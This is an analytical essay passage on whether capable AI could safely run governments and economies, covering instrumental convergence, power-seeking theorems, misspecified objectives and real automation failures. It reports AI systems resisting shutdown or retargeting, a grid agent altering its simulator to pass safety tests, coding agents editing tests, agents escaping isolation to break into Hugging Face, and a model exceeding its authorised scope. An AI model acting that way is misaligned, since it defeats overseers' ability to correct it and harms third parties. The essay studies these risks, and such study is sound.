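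The researcher Carl Shulman proposed the plan that Bentham's Bulldog considers perhaps the most promising. Developers would build several superintelligences with different *epistemic constitutions*, or rules for forming beliefs. For example, one might give more weight to intuitions about particular cases, and another to simple theories. Developers would test them on questions with checkable answers, in fields such as mathematics, physics and forecasting. They would then trust the best performers' answers about values, so nobody would have to grade moral arguments.

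The contest can distinguish between constitutions only where the difference affects their scores. Two machines might predict the effects of a congestion charge equally well, but if one counted everyone's welfare equally and the other gave extra weight to the poorest, no forecasting test would show which was right. Preferring simple theories has worked well in physics but could mislead in ethics, where the instruction to maximise total happiness is very simple and may still be wrong. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges this problem, and adds that reaching the right moral view may depend on starting with the right intuitions. He hopes that a superintelligence would at least lack common human biases, such as caring no more about a disaster that kills a million people than about one that kills a thousand.

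That hope seems reasonable, and it supports his more modest claim that AIs could get closer to the right answers than people do. A machine might be very good at showing a council that the council values a life in one district at ten times a life in another. Some disagreements would probably remain even once everyone's views were consistent and well informed, and Shulman's contest gives no reason to think the best forecaster could settle them.

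If there are no moral truths to find, Bentham's Bulldog proposes that the AIs seek a compromise. They would act like a parliament in which each moral theory had seats in proportion to the number of people who would accept it after ideal reflection. One reader doubted that the necessary data exist. He had voted for Brexit, and he said people who claimed to know why were always wrong. An AI could ask him, but it would still have to guess what he would think after ideal reflection, which nobody has ever completed.

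### What people chose in experiments

The best-known experiments measure whether people prefer what a machine proposes, but no experiment has tested whether a machine finds moral truths. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind published results for the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, which helps small groups find common ground on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Each member writes an opinion. One language model drafts perhaps 32 possible group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system holds a simulated election using those rankings. Members then criticise the winning statement, and the machine revises it. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

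According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), more than 56% of participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. Groups were also less divided afterwards. The first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, but the revised ones gave minority views more than proportional weight.

These results show that the machine is good at writing statements people like, which is what its developers trained it to do. The margin was modest, and the human mediators were not professionals. A statement can also be popular because it avoids the difficult decision. Almost everyone could endorse a promise to reduce traffic while protecting people who depend on their cars, but the council would still not know whether to introduce the charge. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a joint statement, using AI models as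 judges. No method was best at both representing the participants and giving a policymaker something to act on.

In a second line of experiments, machines designed rules for sharing money. In a 2022 study by Raphael Koster and colleagues, also at DeepMind, four players received unequal numbers of coins and decided how many to put into a common pot. The pot grew by 60%, and a rule determined how to divide it. For example, if one player contributes 5 of 10 coins and the other three each contribute their only 2, the pot grows from 11 coins to 17.6.

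| Rule for dividing the pot | Richer player receives | Each poorer player receives |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

The researchers trained simulated players to act and vote as people had, then trained an AI to find a rule those players would vote for. The AI's rule was closest to the last one in the table, and paid very little to players who kept most of their coins. When real people tried both this rule and one designed by humans, the majority voted for the AI's.

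A vote of this kind doesn't show that a rule is fair. Under the last rule in the table, the richer player ends up with 7.5 coins after contributing 5, though she would have had 10 if she had kept all her coins. Three poorer players can outvote her every time, so an AI that learns to win votes may learn to favour them at her expense. That may be just, since she did nothing to deserve a larger endowment, but counting the votes doesn't settle the question. If three of the four players had been rich, the same training might have produced a different rule.

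Later work has paid more attention to whether people can understand the rules. In a 2025 study, Koster and colleagues trained an AI to divide a shared resource so as to maximise the players' total return. The AI was more generous when the resource was plentiful and temporarily gave less to players who gave nothing back. The researchers then wrote a simpler rule that imitated the AI and that they could explain, and players preferred this rule. *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models* (2025) has a language model write its rules in readable form from the start. The task was to return auction proceeds to the bidders without giving them a reason to bid dishonestly. After 65 rounds of revision, the model arrived at a rule that economists had known since 2006, which suggests that a machine can find sound rules.

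*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) studies simulated players who draw on several connected resources. Equal shares could weaken the incentive to contribute, while shares in proportion to contributions could trap players who started with little. Some redistribution helped when resources were scarce. A government could use such simulations to look for flaws in a proposed benefit system, but not to learn how real claimants would respond.

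People can also like a machine's proposal without wanting a machine involved. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) contrasts the Habermas Machine's success with a survey in which 1,850 Germans were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped to run it. They had not seen any of the AI's work, so experience might change their minds. The players in Koster's first game tried both rules before they voted, but citizens choosing whether to let a machine design their tax system would have to decide before they had lived under it. If the majority accepted the system, it would also bind those who voted against it.

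## Would a more capable decision-maker be a safe one?

Suppose a machine could forecast inflation better than any central bank and find plans that no ministry would think of. It seems natural to expect it to be safer than a human government, just as a good driver is safer than a bad one. Capability does prevent some accidents. But passengers benefit from a driver's skill only if she is taking them where they want to go, and a skilled kidnapper is more dangerous than a clumsy one. The argument against relying on capability runs as follows:

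1. A system can be highly capable whatever its goal is.
2. Most goals give a capable system reasons to keep resources and to avoid shutdown.
3. Nobody can yet write down everything that people value, or reliably verify what a trained system pursues.
4. So a more capable system can do more harm than a less capable one, and people may find it harder to stop.

Capability alone is therefore no reason to expect safety. Whether harm is likely depends on how well supported each premise is.

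### Skill and goals

The first premise is usually called the *orthogonality thesis*, a name Bostrom gave it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at predicting, planning and working out how to achieve goals. A machine could excel at all three and use them to count the grains of sand on one island. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell points out that a self-driving car doesn't start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17 as its driving improves.

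One objection comes from moral realism, the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral truths are as real as mathematical ones, a future AI that was a genuine moral agent would follow them, whether or not its designers wanted it to. Bostrom answers that a machine could plan superbly and still lack whatever it takes to grasp moral facts fully. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who never cares about pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be very good at planning, for instance by scheduling all his operations for Tuesdays. The objection is also less reassuring than it sounds, because if the moral truth turned out to be that people matter less than they think, a machine that followed it would act on that too.

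Bostrom's best-known example is a superintelligence that is told to make paperclips and turns the whole Earth into them, including its people. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls such stories highly unrealistic because intelligence evolved to help organisms survive, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs. That describes animals well, but an AI learns from whatever tasks its developers choose, so any values it picks up along with its skills will reflect what the training rewarded.

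The objection does expose a limit of the orthogonality thesis. The thesis is about which combinations of skill and goal are possible, so it rules out any guarantee that a more capable system will have safe goals. But developers don't choose goals at random, and the thesis doesn't show how likely dangerous ones are.

### Reasons to avoid shutdown

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would have "basic drives", tendencies that will be present unless somebody counteracts them. Bostrom turned this into the *instrumental convergence thesis*, which holds that many intelligent agents would probably pursue certain intermediate aims, such as surviving and keeping their goals unchanged, because these aims help with so many final goals. He thought the word "drive" was misleading. People have no drive to fill in their tax returns, but most of them do it because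 the trouble caused by not doing it would interfere with their other goals.

Imagine a machine whose only goal is to keep inflation at 2%. If the central bank switches it off in March, it cannot hold inflation at 2% in April, so it has a reason to stay on even if it has no fear of death. It also has a reason to resist a new target, because it would not keep inflation at 2% if it were aiming at 3%. But it would have no reason to resist shutdown if it expected its replacement to control inflation equally well.

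Some prominent scientists think people who fear a takeover wrongly assume that machines will have human motives. Russell quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who says such fears "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He also quotes Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, who says machines will have no instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in. Pinker and LeCun are right that nobody should expect a machine to enjoy ruling. But Russell replies that staying on is useful for almost any objective people might give a machine, so the inflation machine resists shutdown without any such emotion.

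An agent can have a reason to seek power and stronger reasons not to. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies this shows that many agents will seek it, let alone seek enough to disempower humanity permanently. He writes that money would help him with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The inflation machine has no other goals to hold it back. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether developers will build systems with only one goal, or too few.

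In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to give a mathematical basis to the argument that machines would seek power. In a simplified version, a machine can let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If we assign four different values to the four outcomes at random, shutdown is best only a quarter of the time. They also proved a more general result. Suppose one choice leaves open a copy of every future that another choice leaves open, and perhaps more. Then at least as many ways of shuffling the values among the outcomes favour the first choice as favour the second.

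Thorstad answers with a thought experiment called Dreamland. Engineers replace a machine's off state with an inescapable dream in which it can move among many harmless states, such as counting sheep. If there are ten of these states and three outcomes outside, the best of the thirteen lies in the dream ten times out of thirteen. By the same reasoning, most machines would choose the dream. Anyone who objects that a sensible machine would regard ten ways of counting sheep as much the same has given up the idea that counting outcomes predicts behaviour. A real machine also acts on its one set of values, rather than on all the ways to shuffle them.

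Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the claim. He treats power as the ability to bring about a wider range of results, and shows that an agent with unknown goals will tend to choose the option that clearly offers more power, if there is one. But often neither option clearly offers more. An agent that is content with almost anything will want to guard against a few disasters, while one that is hard to please will want to make a few rare outcomes more likely, so we can't tell which option offers more power without knowing the agent's goal.

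The theory therefore predicts little about an agent surrounded by rivals of similar strength. It predicts most about an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Almost any agent that maximises expected utility would be tempted by that chance, unless its prospects were already very good or it would lose a great deal by trying. This is awkward for advocates of machine control, because giving one machine final authority over an economy would move it closer to the position where Tarsney's reasoning applies best. However, he does not claim that real AI systems will have anything like random goals, and he is unsure how hard alignment will be.

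### The good left out of the objective

A machine can do damage without seeking power, if its objective leaves out something people value. Suppose a town has 100 plots of land and uses *a* of them for housing and *b* for parks. People's welfare is √*a* + √*b*, so each extra plot of either kind helps them less than the one before. The town tells a machine to maximise housing, which is easy to count.

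| Housing plots (*a*) | Park plots (*b*) | Machine's score | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 10 | 12.6 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 70 | 30 | 70 | 13.8 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 10.0 |

If the town starts with 10 plots of housing, the first 40 plots that the machine converts to housing make people better off, so anyone who judged it by its early record would approve. Every later conversion makes people worse off while the machine's score keeps rising. A mediocre machine that got stuck at 70 plots of housing would leave people with a welfare of 13.8, while a more capable one would convert every plot and leave them with 10.

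Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that this pattern is general. In their model, people value several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each, but resources are limited, so more of one eventually requires less of another. The machine has a fixed objective that rises with some of these attributes and ignores the rest. Under these assumptions, if the machine's optimisation converges, every attribute missing from the objective ends up at its lowest possible level, which in the town means no parks.

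The harm depends on how low the missing attribute can fall and on what can replace it. Parkland cannot fall below zero plots, so welfare stops falling at 10, but a town's savings can go far below zero because it can borrow. A second theorem covers such cases. If extreme states of the world are always either impossible or undesirable, and a missing attribute can fall far enough, the machine might push people below any given level of welfare, however low.

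Defenders of machine control might reply that a superintelligence would weigh thousands of variables, not one. This sometimes helps. If welfare is the sum of the square roots of 100 goods, and the machine accounts for only 99 of them, it will produce none of the last one, but total welfare will be only about 0.5% below its maximum. The loss is much larger if people cannot do without the missing good. Had the town's welfare been √(*a* × *b*), it would have fallen from 50 at an even split to 0. If the hundredth good is drinkable water, managing the other 99 well cannot make up for its absence, and the machine will not be able to detect the omission from its own calculations.

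Nobody writing an objective for a machine would forget about water, but people do forget less obvious things. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares a designer writing an objective to a lawyer drafting a contract, because both have to turn what somebody intends into terms that another party will act on. No contract covers every contingency, but a court can settle a dispute over an omission by asking what reasonable parties would have meant. A machine that simply maximises its objective treats whatever the objective doesn't mention as worthless.

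Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe two remedies. The machine could leave everything outside its objective unchanged, but this is hard to arrange when nobody has a full list of those things. Alternatively, people could keep revising the objective. The town council could solve its problem by checking the map every month and telling the machine to stop at 50 plots. This works only if the machine changes the world more slowly than people can react and lets them revise its instructions. The second condition is called corrigibility, and the inflation machine already had a reason to resist such revisions.

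### How much would people have to specify?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to measure how much information a safe objective would need. Their newer theorem, in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, concerns a very capable machine that pursues a fixed objective and judges only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. They call its performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the result of acting at random and the result of skilfully pursuing an arbitrary goal. Acting at random is fairly safe in their model, since an untrained robot, for example, will probably fall over and stay there.

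To stay above the threshold, the objective must contain at least this much information about what people want:

bits ≥ *D* / *p*

Here *p* is the highest chance that a capable machine could bring about any one exact outcome, averaged over the circumstances it might face. *D* measures the gap between safe performance and performance under an arbitrary goal. If safe performance is 0.5 and an arbitrary goal yields about 0.01, *D* is about 2.3 bits. With *p* at one in a million, the minimum is 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which is smaller than most phone photos. With *p* at one in a trillion, it is about 290 gigabytes.

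Marklund and colleagues think that realistic requirements would be prohibitive. In their example, an AI maintains the software for an electricity grid, and describing a single outcome might take terabytes. The objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes, since most would turn out to be unattainable. But their main theorem assumes that learning how people feel about one outcome reveals nothing about any other, whereas human values are similar enough that somebody who learns that people in Paris hate blackouts can make a good guess about people in Rome. A second version of the theorem allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups, which is still pessimistic.

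Their grid example is more persuasive than the estimate. The machine's objective rewards it for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because equipment shuts itself down when a sensor reading gets too high, so the machine raises the limits, then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. These changes improve its scores but increase the risk of a catastrophic blackout. An engineer could easily forbid that trick once she had thought of it, but she would have to think of all the others too.

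Like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, they find that restraint can help. If people limit a machine's capability by the right amount, even one with a crude objective can produce better results than no machine.

### Knowing what people meant

It seems that a machine clever enough to run an electricity grid would also understand that people don't want a blackout. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) attributes a version of this argument to Pinker. Russell quotes a similar one from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who said a program could not be smart enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its goals without understanding the problems it was causing for people.

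Russell accepts that the machine might understand perfectly well what people want, but he argues that its objective gives it no reason to care. A tax adviser who finds a loophole usually knows what the legislature intended, and that knowledge helps her exploit the loophole. In the same way, a machine that knew exactly how much people loved their parks would still build on them if its objective counted only houses. The objection fails because understanding a wish doesn't always produce a desire to fulfil it, as the tax adviser shows.

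Language models nevertheless change the argument considerably. Older examples of misdirected machines come mostly from simple systems that had no information about people. Thorstad describes an agent rewarded for having few visibly unwatered tomatoes, which learned to put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, learned to pursue the keys themselves, and where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. A language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, so it already has detailed information about what people mean, and they can give it instructions in ordinary language without first reducing them to a formula.

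Thorstad tried this with GPT-4o, which was already far from the best model. He told it to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, as a machine does in one of Russell's scenarios. The reply was that it would not, and that its purpose would be to save lives, not to cause unnecessary harm.

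The answer shows that the model can identify what people mean by curing cancer. It is weaker evidence of what the model would do with a laboratory and a deadline, because giving the right answer requires no trade-off. After language models have learned from text, developers train them further, often by rewarding them for passing tests or winning human approval, and this can make their behaviour diverge from what they learned from text. Marklund and colleagues cite recent reports of coding agents that altered the tests they were supposed to pass. Such agents can write competent programs, so they could presumably also have explained that their users wanted the programs to work.

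Language models make it much less likely that a machine will do harm by taking an instruction absurdly literally. They provide less evidence that a machine will do what it understands an instruction to mean when something else earns a higher score. Developers cannot yet settle the question by examining a model's internals, because even current models are hard to interpret. Tests of behaviour are also limited, because a system with a harmful goal would have a reason to behave well until the tests were over.

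### A ruler who needs its subjects

Even a misaligned superintelligence might have selfish reasons to treat people tolerably. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson 2026, first released in November 2025) applies the economics of rulers and bandits to a machine that gives no weight to human welfare. The machine needs zinc to make paperclips, and people own the zinc. If a government can punish theft severely, and punishing costs less than tolerating the theft, the machine will buy the zinc rather than steal it.

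Thompson then takes away people's protections one at a time. If no government can punish the machine but there are rival machines nearby, people can move their mines to a less greedy one, so each machine has a reason to take less. If one machine has no rivals, it can still lose by taking too much, because people who lose everything have no reason to keep digging. The machine will tax people instead of robbing them if

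δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

where *S* is what it gets in the first year by taking everything, *s* is what it gets in each later year after doing so, *T* is what it gets each year from a tax, and δ is how much it values next year's zinc compared with this year's. If *S* is 100 tonnes, *s* is 10 and *T* is 40, the machine will choose the tax as long as δ is at least two-thirds. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, since it doesn't age. He warns that attempts to make AI safer by giving it only short-term goals could backfire, because an impatient machine would grab everything at once.

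In Thompson's bleakest case, the machine has only one opportunity to take anything. People can respond by producing just enough for themselves, which leaves little to steal, so a patient machine will pay them in advance to produce more. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires a machine that nobody can punish or escape and that cares too little about the future.

This is a useful correction to the assumption that a powerful, misaligned machine must destroy everyone, but its weak point is *s*. If the machine can seize the mines and get 50 tonnes a year by running them with robots, taking everything is better for it than taxing people at 40, however patient it is. Thompson answers that a superintelligence would have better things to do than dig for zinc, so it would gain by leaving that work to people. Doing so may save its attention, but people also use land and energy. Farmers replaced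 their horses with tractors even though they had plenty of other things to do.

The good outcomes in the model are also only relatively good. Thompson calls the machine without rivals a rational autocrat, and says the same logic could make it a rational slave-owner. This may comfort people who fear extinction, but it describes fairly exactly what worries people who fear domination.

### Keeping control from outside

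Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer a more practical scepticism in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to spread through the economy gradually, as electricity did. They distinguish a system's capability from its power, which depends on what people connect it to, and argue that people can limit that power with familiar tools like audits, monitoring and access restrictions, without first solving alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor also think a system that badly misread instructions would fail in minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with important ones.

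This is probably the best reply to the step from capability to harm. A brilliant machine that can move interest rates by only a quarter of a point a month can do less damage than a stupid one with no limits. But the reply helps advocates of machine control very little, because Narayanan and Kapoor want people to stay in charge, and giving a machine final authority would remove the limits their confidence depends on. A good record in minor jobs may also be misleading if the machine's objective is incomplete, as in the town with too few houses, where the machine's first 40 decisions were all good.

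### The incidents of 2026

By 2026 there was some evidence from real systems. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

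In September OpenAI shelved the planned October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Developers' risk ratings are harder to interpret, because the companies are rating their own products and the ratings measure different things. In its September post *Path to Astra*, OpenAI rated the earlier GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, the first of its models to reach that level, and released it with restrictions. That rating describes what the model could do, while Anthropic's low risk rating for its July models reflects what is likely to happen. A model could be very dangerous by the first standard and fairly safe by the second, as long as it keeps behaving well and the safeguards around it keep working.

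None of these systems is a superintelligence, so they cannot show how one would behave. But they show that a system can exceed its authority without being better than people at nearly everything, and without any sign that it aims to rule. The agents seem to have treated another company's computers as a means to a better score, the kind of behaviour Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. However, a hacking test rewards breaking into computers, so the attack is weaker evidence of how the same model would behave if a central bank asked it to set interest rates.

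Sceptics can fairly point out that OpenAI contained the agents and later held back a model that failed its tests, as the maker of any other risky product might. But OpenAI was slow to recognise its role in the July attack. The attack ended on 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company worked out only on the 20th that its own agents were probably responsible. If a central bank took a week to discover what its machine had done, it would have little chance to veto the action.

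## What happened when machines were given decisions

Software already decides which power stations run. On the largest American grid, which serves about 67 million people, it calculates new instructions every five minutes, and hardly anyone objects. Other decisions given to machines have gone much worse. A machine's decisions can turn out badly because it isn't capable enough, because its rule or objective is wrong, or because nobody is accountable for the results. A superintelligence would help with the first problem, but perhaps not with the other two.

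### Choosing which power stations run

In many countries, power station owners tell the grid operator how much electricity they can produce and at what price. Software accepts the offers, starting with the cheapest, until supply meets demand.

| Plant | Capacity (MW) | Offer per megawatt-hour | Cheapest plan (MW) | Plan if plant A's power line carries only 300 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind farm | 300 | $0 | 300 | 300 |
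| Gas plant A | 400 | $40 | 400 | 300 |
| Gas plant B | 400 | $60 | 200 | 300 |
| Oil plant | 200 | $150 | 0 | 0 |
| Cost of the hour | | | $28,000 | $30,000 |

This is a small example of Kantorovich's linear programming. The weak power line has a shadow price of $20, because each extra megawatt it could carry would replace $60 electricity with $40 electricity. A real grid has thousands of lines, and the software also keeps enough plants in reserve to cover the sudden loss of any one plant.

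The arrangement works partly because few people dispute the objective, which is to meet demand as cheaply as possible without overloading the lines. Feedback is also fast. If supply falls short, the frequency of the current drops within seconds, and automatic controls respond. Human operators can overrule the software. The software's job is also narrow, since it runs existing plants and doesn't decide whether to build new ones or who can afford heating.

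Automated rules can fail in conditions that nobody planned for. In February 2021 a winter storm froze power stations in Texas, and the grid operator cut off millions of homes. Those homes no longer counted as demand, so the software at times calculated a price of about $1,200 per megawatt-hour, although the market's design called for $9,000 in an extreme shortage. The software had correctly applied a bad rule, and a more capable program following the same rule would have produced the same price. The state regulator ordered the higher price, but it stayed in force for about 32 hours after the forced blackouts ended. The market's independent monitor called this a $16 billion error, which it could find because the prices and the order were public.

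### Robodebt

Australia began its Robodebt scheme in 2015 to find people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. The scheme compared the income recipients had reported with tax records, which often gave only a yearly total. It divided that total by 26 to estimate what each person had earned per fortnight.

Suppose a woman earns $26,000 in the first 13 fortnights of the year, then loses her job and claims unemployment benefit. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the benefit is $550 a fortnight and falls by 60 cents for every dollar of income above $150.

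| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned | $2,000 | $0 |
| What averaging shows | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | $0 | $550 |
| Benefit due on her true income | $0 | $550 |
| Benefit due on the averaged income | she made no claim | $40 |

She reported everything honestly and owes nothing. But averaging makes it look as if she was overpaid $510 in each of 13 fortnights, so she gets a demand for $6,630. The method is reliable for people with a steady income, but people who need unemployment benefit for part of a year are among the least likely to have one.

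Australia's Robodebt scheme could raise a debt without any official looking into the case, and it left the welfare recipient to disprove it. If the recipient couldn't find payslips from several years earlier, the figure based on averaged income could stand. By contrast, an American judge who sees a defendant's score from COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending, still has to decide the sentence.

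The government raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reports that it wrongfully recovered more than $750 million of this from 381,000 people and reached a $1.2 billion settlement with victims in 2020. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000, presumably because it defines them more broadly.

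The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, concluded that averaging, as the scheme used it, was inaccurate and unlawful. JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023) quotes the Commission's description of Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Lawyers in the social services department warned in 2014 that the method was probably unlawful, but the proposal that ministers considered the next year left the warning out. The Commission found that Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, had allowed the cabinet to be misled by failing to ask why the legal advice had apparently changed. Morrison rejected the finding. In 2017 a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals ruled several times that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The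 department did not appeal against those rulings, but it kept using the method. A sealed chapter of the Commission's report recommended that the authorities consider action against several people.

The program did its division correctly, but the rule it followed was wrong. The scheme lasted more than four years because the people who could have stopped it ignored the warnings. A more capable machine might have noticed that many claimants worked for only part of the year, but lawyers had already told officials that averaging was a problem. Officials who wanted the savings could also have used such a machine to find more people to charge.

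### The flash crash

Unlike Robodebt, which was one program applying one rule, the crash of 6 May 2010 involved many trading programs belonging to different firms. Together they caused American share prices to collapse and recover within about half an hour. The staffs of the CFTC and SEC, the two federal agencies that regulate futures and shares, published the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

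An investment company wanted to protect itself against falling share prices by selling 75,000 futures contracts, which Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*, valued at over $4 billion. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the company used an algorithm that fed orders into the market at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how little time the sale took.

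Trading volume is a poor guide to how many people want to buy. Suppose 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, and the algorithm, which sells 9% of the previous minute's volume, sells 900 in the next. High-speed trading firms buy them but don't want to hold them for long, so their programs start selling the contracts to one another. If that raises the volume to 30,000 without bringing in any new buyers, the algorithm sells 2,700.

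Something like this happened at about 2:45 that afternoon. In one 14-second period, the high-speed firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The futures fell by more than 5% in under five minutes. Traders who profit from price gaps between markets then spread the fall to shares. Many firms' programs stopped trading as a precaution, which left so few bids that some shares sold for a cent. The futures exchange's software halted trading for five seconds, buyers returned, and most prices had recovered by three o'clock.

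Some people dispute that the big sale was to blame. Chilton, a commissioner at the futures regulator, said there was no single culprit and pointed out that bad economic news from Europe had made traders nervous all day. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reports that some people in the business found the official explanation unconvincing. American prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty to fraud and market manipulation in 2016.

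According to the official account, the selling algorithm had a bad instruction, and a more capable program that was free to watch the price would probably have slowed down. Within the previous year, the company had sold a similar amount over more than five hours, with people involved, without causing a crash. But the high-speed programs were avoiding losses, as their owners wanted, and better versions might only have left the market sooner. Nobody was responsible for how all the programs behaved together, and making each one more capable would not have changed that. Regulators responded by extending automatic trading pauses to individual shares. A country that replaced its ministries with dozens of competing machines might need a similar safeguard, even if every machine was excellent at its job.

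### AI shopkeepers

The trading programs of 2010 followed fairly narrow rules, but language models can attempt a manager's whole job, and since 2025 several have run small businesses. In the first test, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was little more than a fridge with baskets on top. The model, called Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and answered customers, while people restocked it.

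Anthropic's model Claude lost money when it ran a small shop in the company's office. It passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and told customers to send money to an account that didn't exist. It once claimed it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic's employees easily talked it into discounts. When one of them pointed out that nearly all its customers were employees, it announced that it would end the discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

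A second phase went better. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how newer Claude models received better tools, including a record of what each item had cost, and instructions to check prices and delivery times before answering customers. Weeks with losses became rare. Because Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions together, the improvement doesn't show how much a more capable model achieves by itself. Anthropic thought making the models follow procedures was among the changes that helped most.

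Another addition, an AI chief executive, was less useful. It was supposed to stop Claudius from being too generous, but it approved about eight times as many lenient requests as it refused. It ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots, which suggests that a copy of a machine may be a poor check on it. Both were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions in advance, until an employee told them about a 1958 law that bans such deals. Claudius also offered someone a job as a security guard for less than California's minimum wage. Anthropic suspects that many of these mistakes came from training the models to be helpful, which led them to do business like a friend who wants to be nice. If so, the shop's trouble was partly a wrong objective, since a model that can work out a profit margin is already intelligent enough to refuse a discount.

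In 2026 Andon Labs tried larger businesses. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes one of them, a San Francisco shop selling snacks, candles and books. Luna, another Claude-based agent, received $100,000 and a company card and managed human employees. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that the shop was down $62,000 after four months. If that figure includes the rent of $7,500 a month, rent accounts for almost half of it. Luna approved every request for time off, even when that left nobody to open the shop, and posted one employee's salary where the others could read it. In August it dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten its own attendance policy and needed reminding.

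Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm under an agent called Mona, which at first ran on Google's Gemini. Mona arranged the electricity and advertised for baristas competently enough, but it also bought canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used and 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that in about a month the café took $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. Andon Labs blamed the model's limited memory, because Mona could no longer see its older orders.

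Some of Mona's mistakes made work for people who had not agreed to take part. Mona sent suppliers emails marked "EMERGENCY" to undo its own orders, and the police had to send one of its submissions back for revision. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) objected to this and thinks a person should approve any action that affects outsiders.

By November, Mona had stopped ordering fresh food altogether because unsold pastries had gone to waste in the summer. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI* (2026) reports that the only thing left to eat was a wrapped chocolate ball that keeps at room temperature. Office workers came in at lunchtime, found the display case empty and left. By then Andon Labs had moved Mona to a newer OpenAI model. Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026) reports that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that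 on many days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in. Reducing waste had become a proxy objective, a measurable target that stands in for what people value. Mona cut waste almost to nothing but left customers with little to eat, much as the town-planning machine built over the parks.

This alone does not show that people would have done better. New cafés often lose money, and Andon Labs did not run a second one with a human manager for comparison. The rubber gloves are still good evidence of weak capability, and better memory should prevent such mistakes. A more capable manager might also have seen that customers want lunch, since its instructions were to make a profit, not to eliminate waste.

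### Skill without scruple

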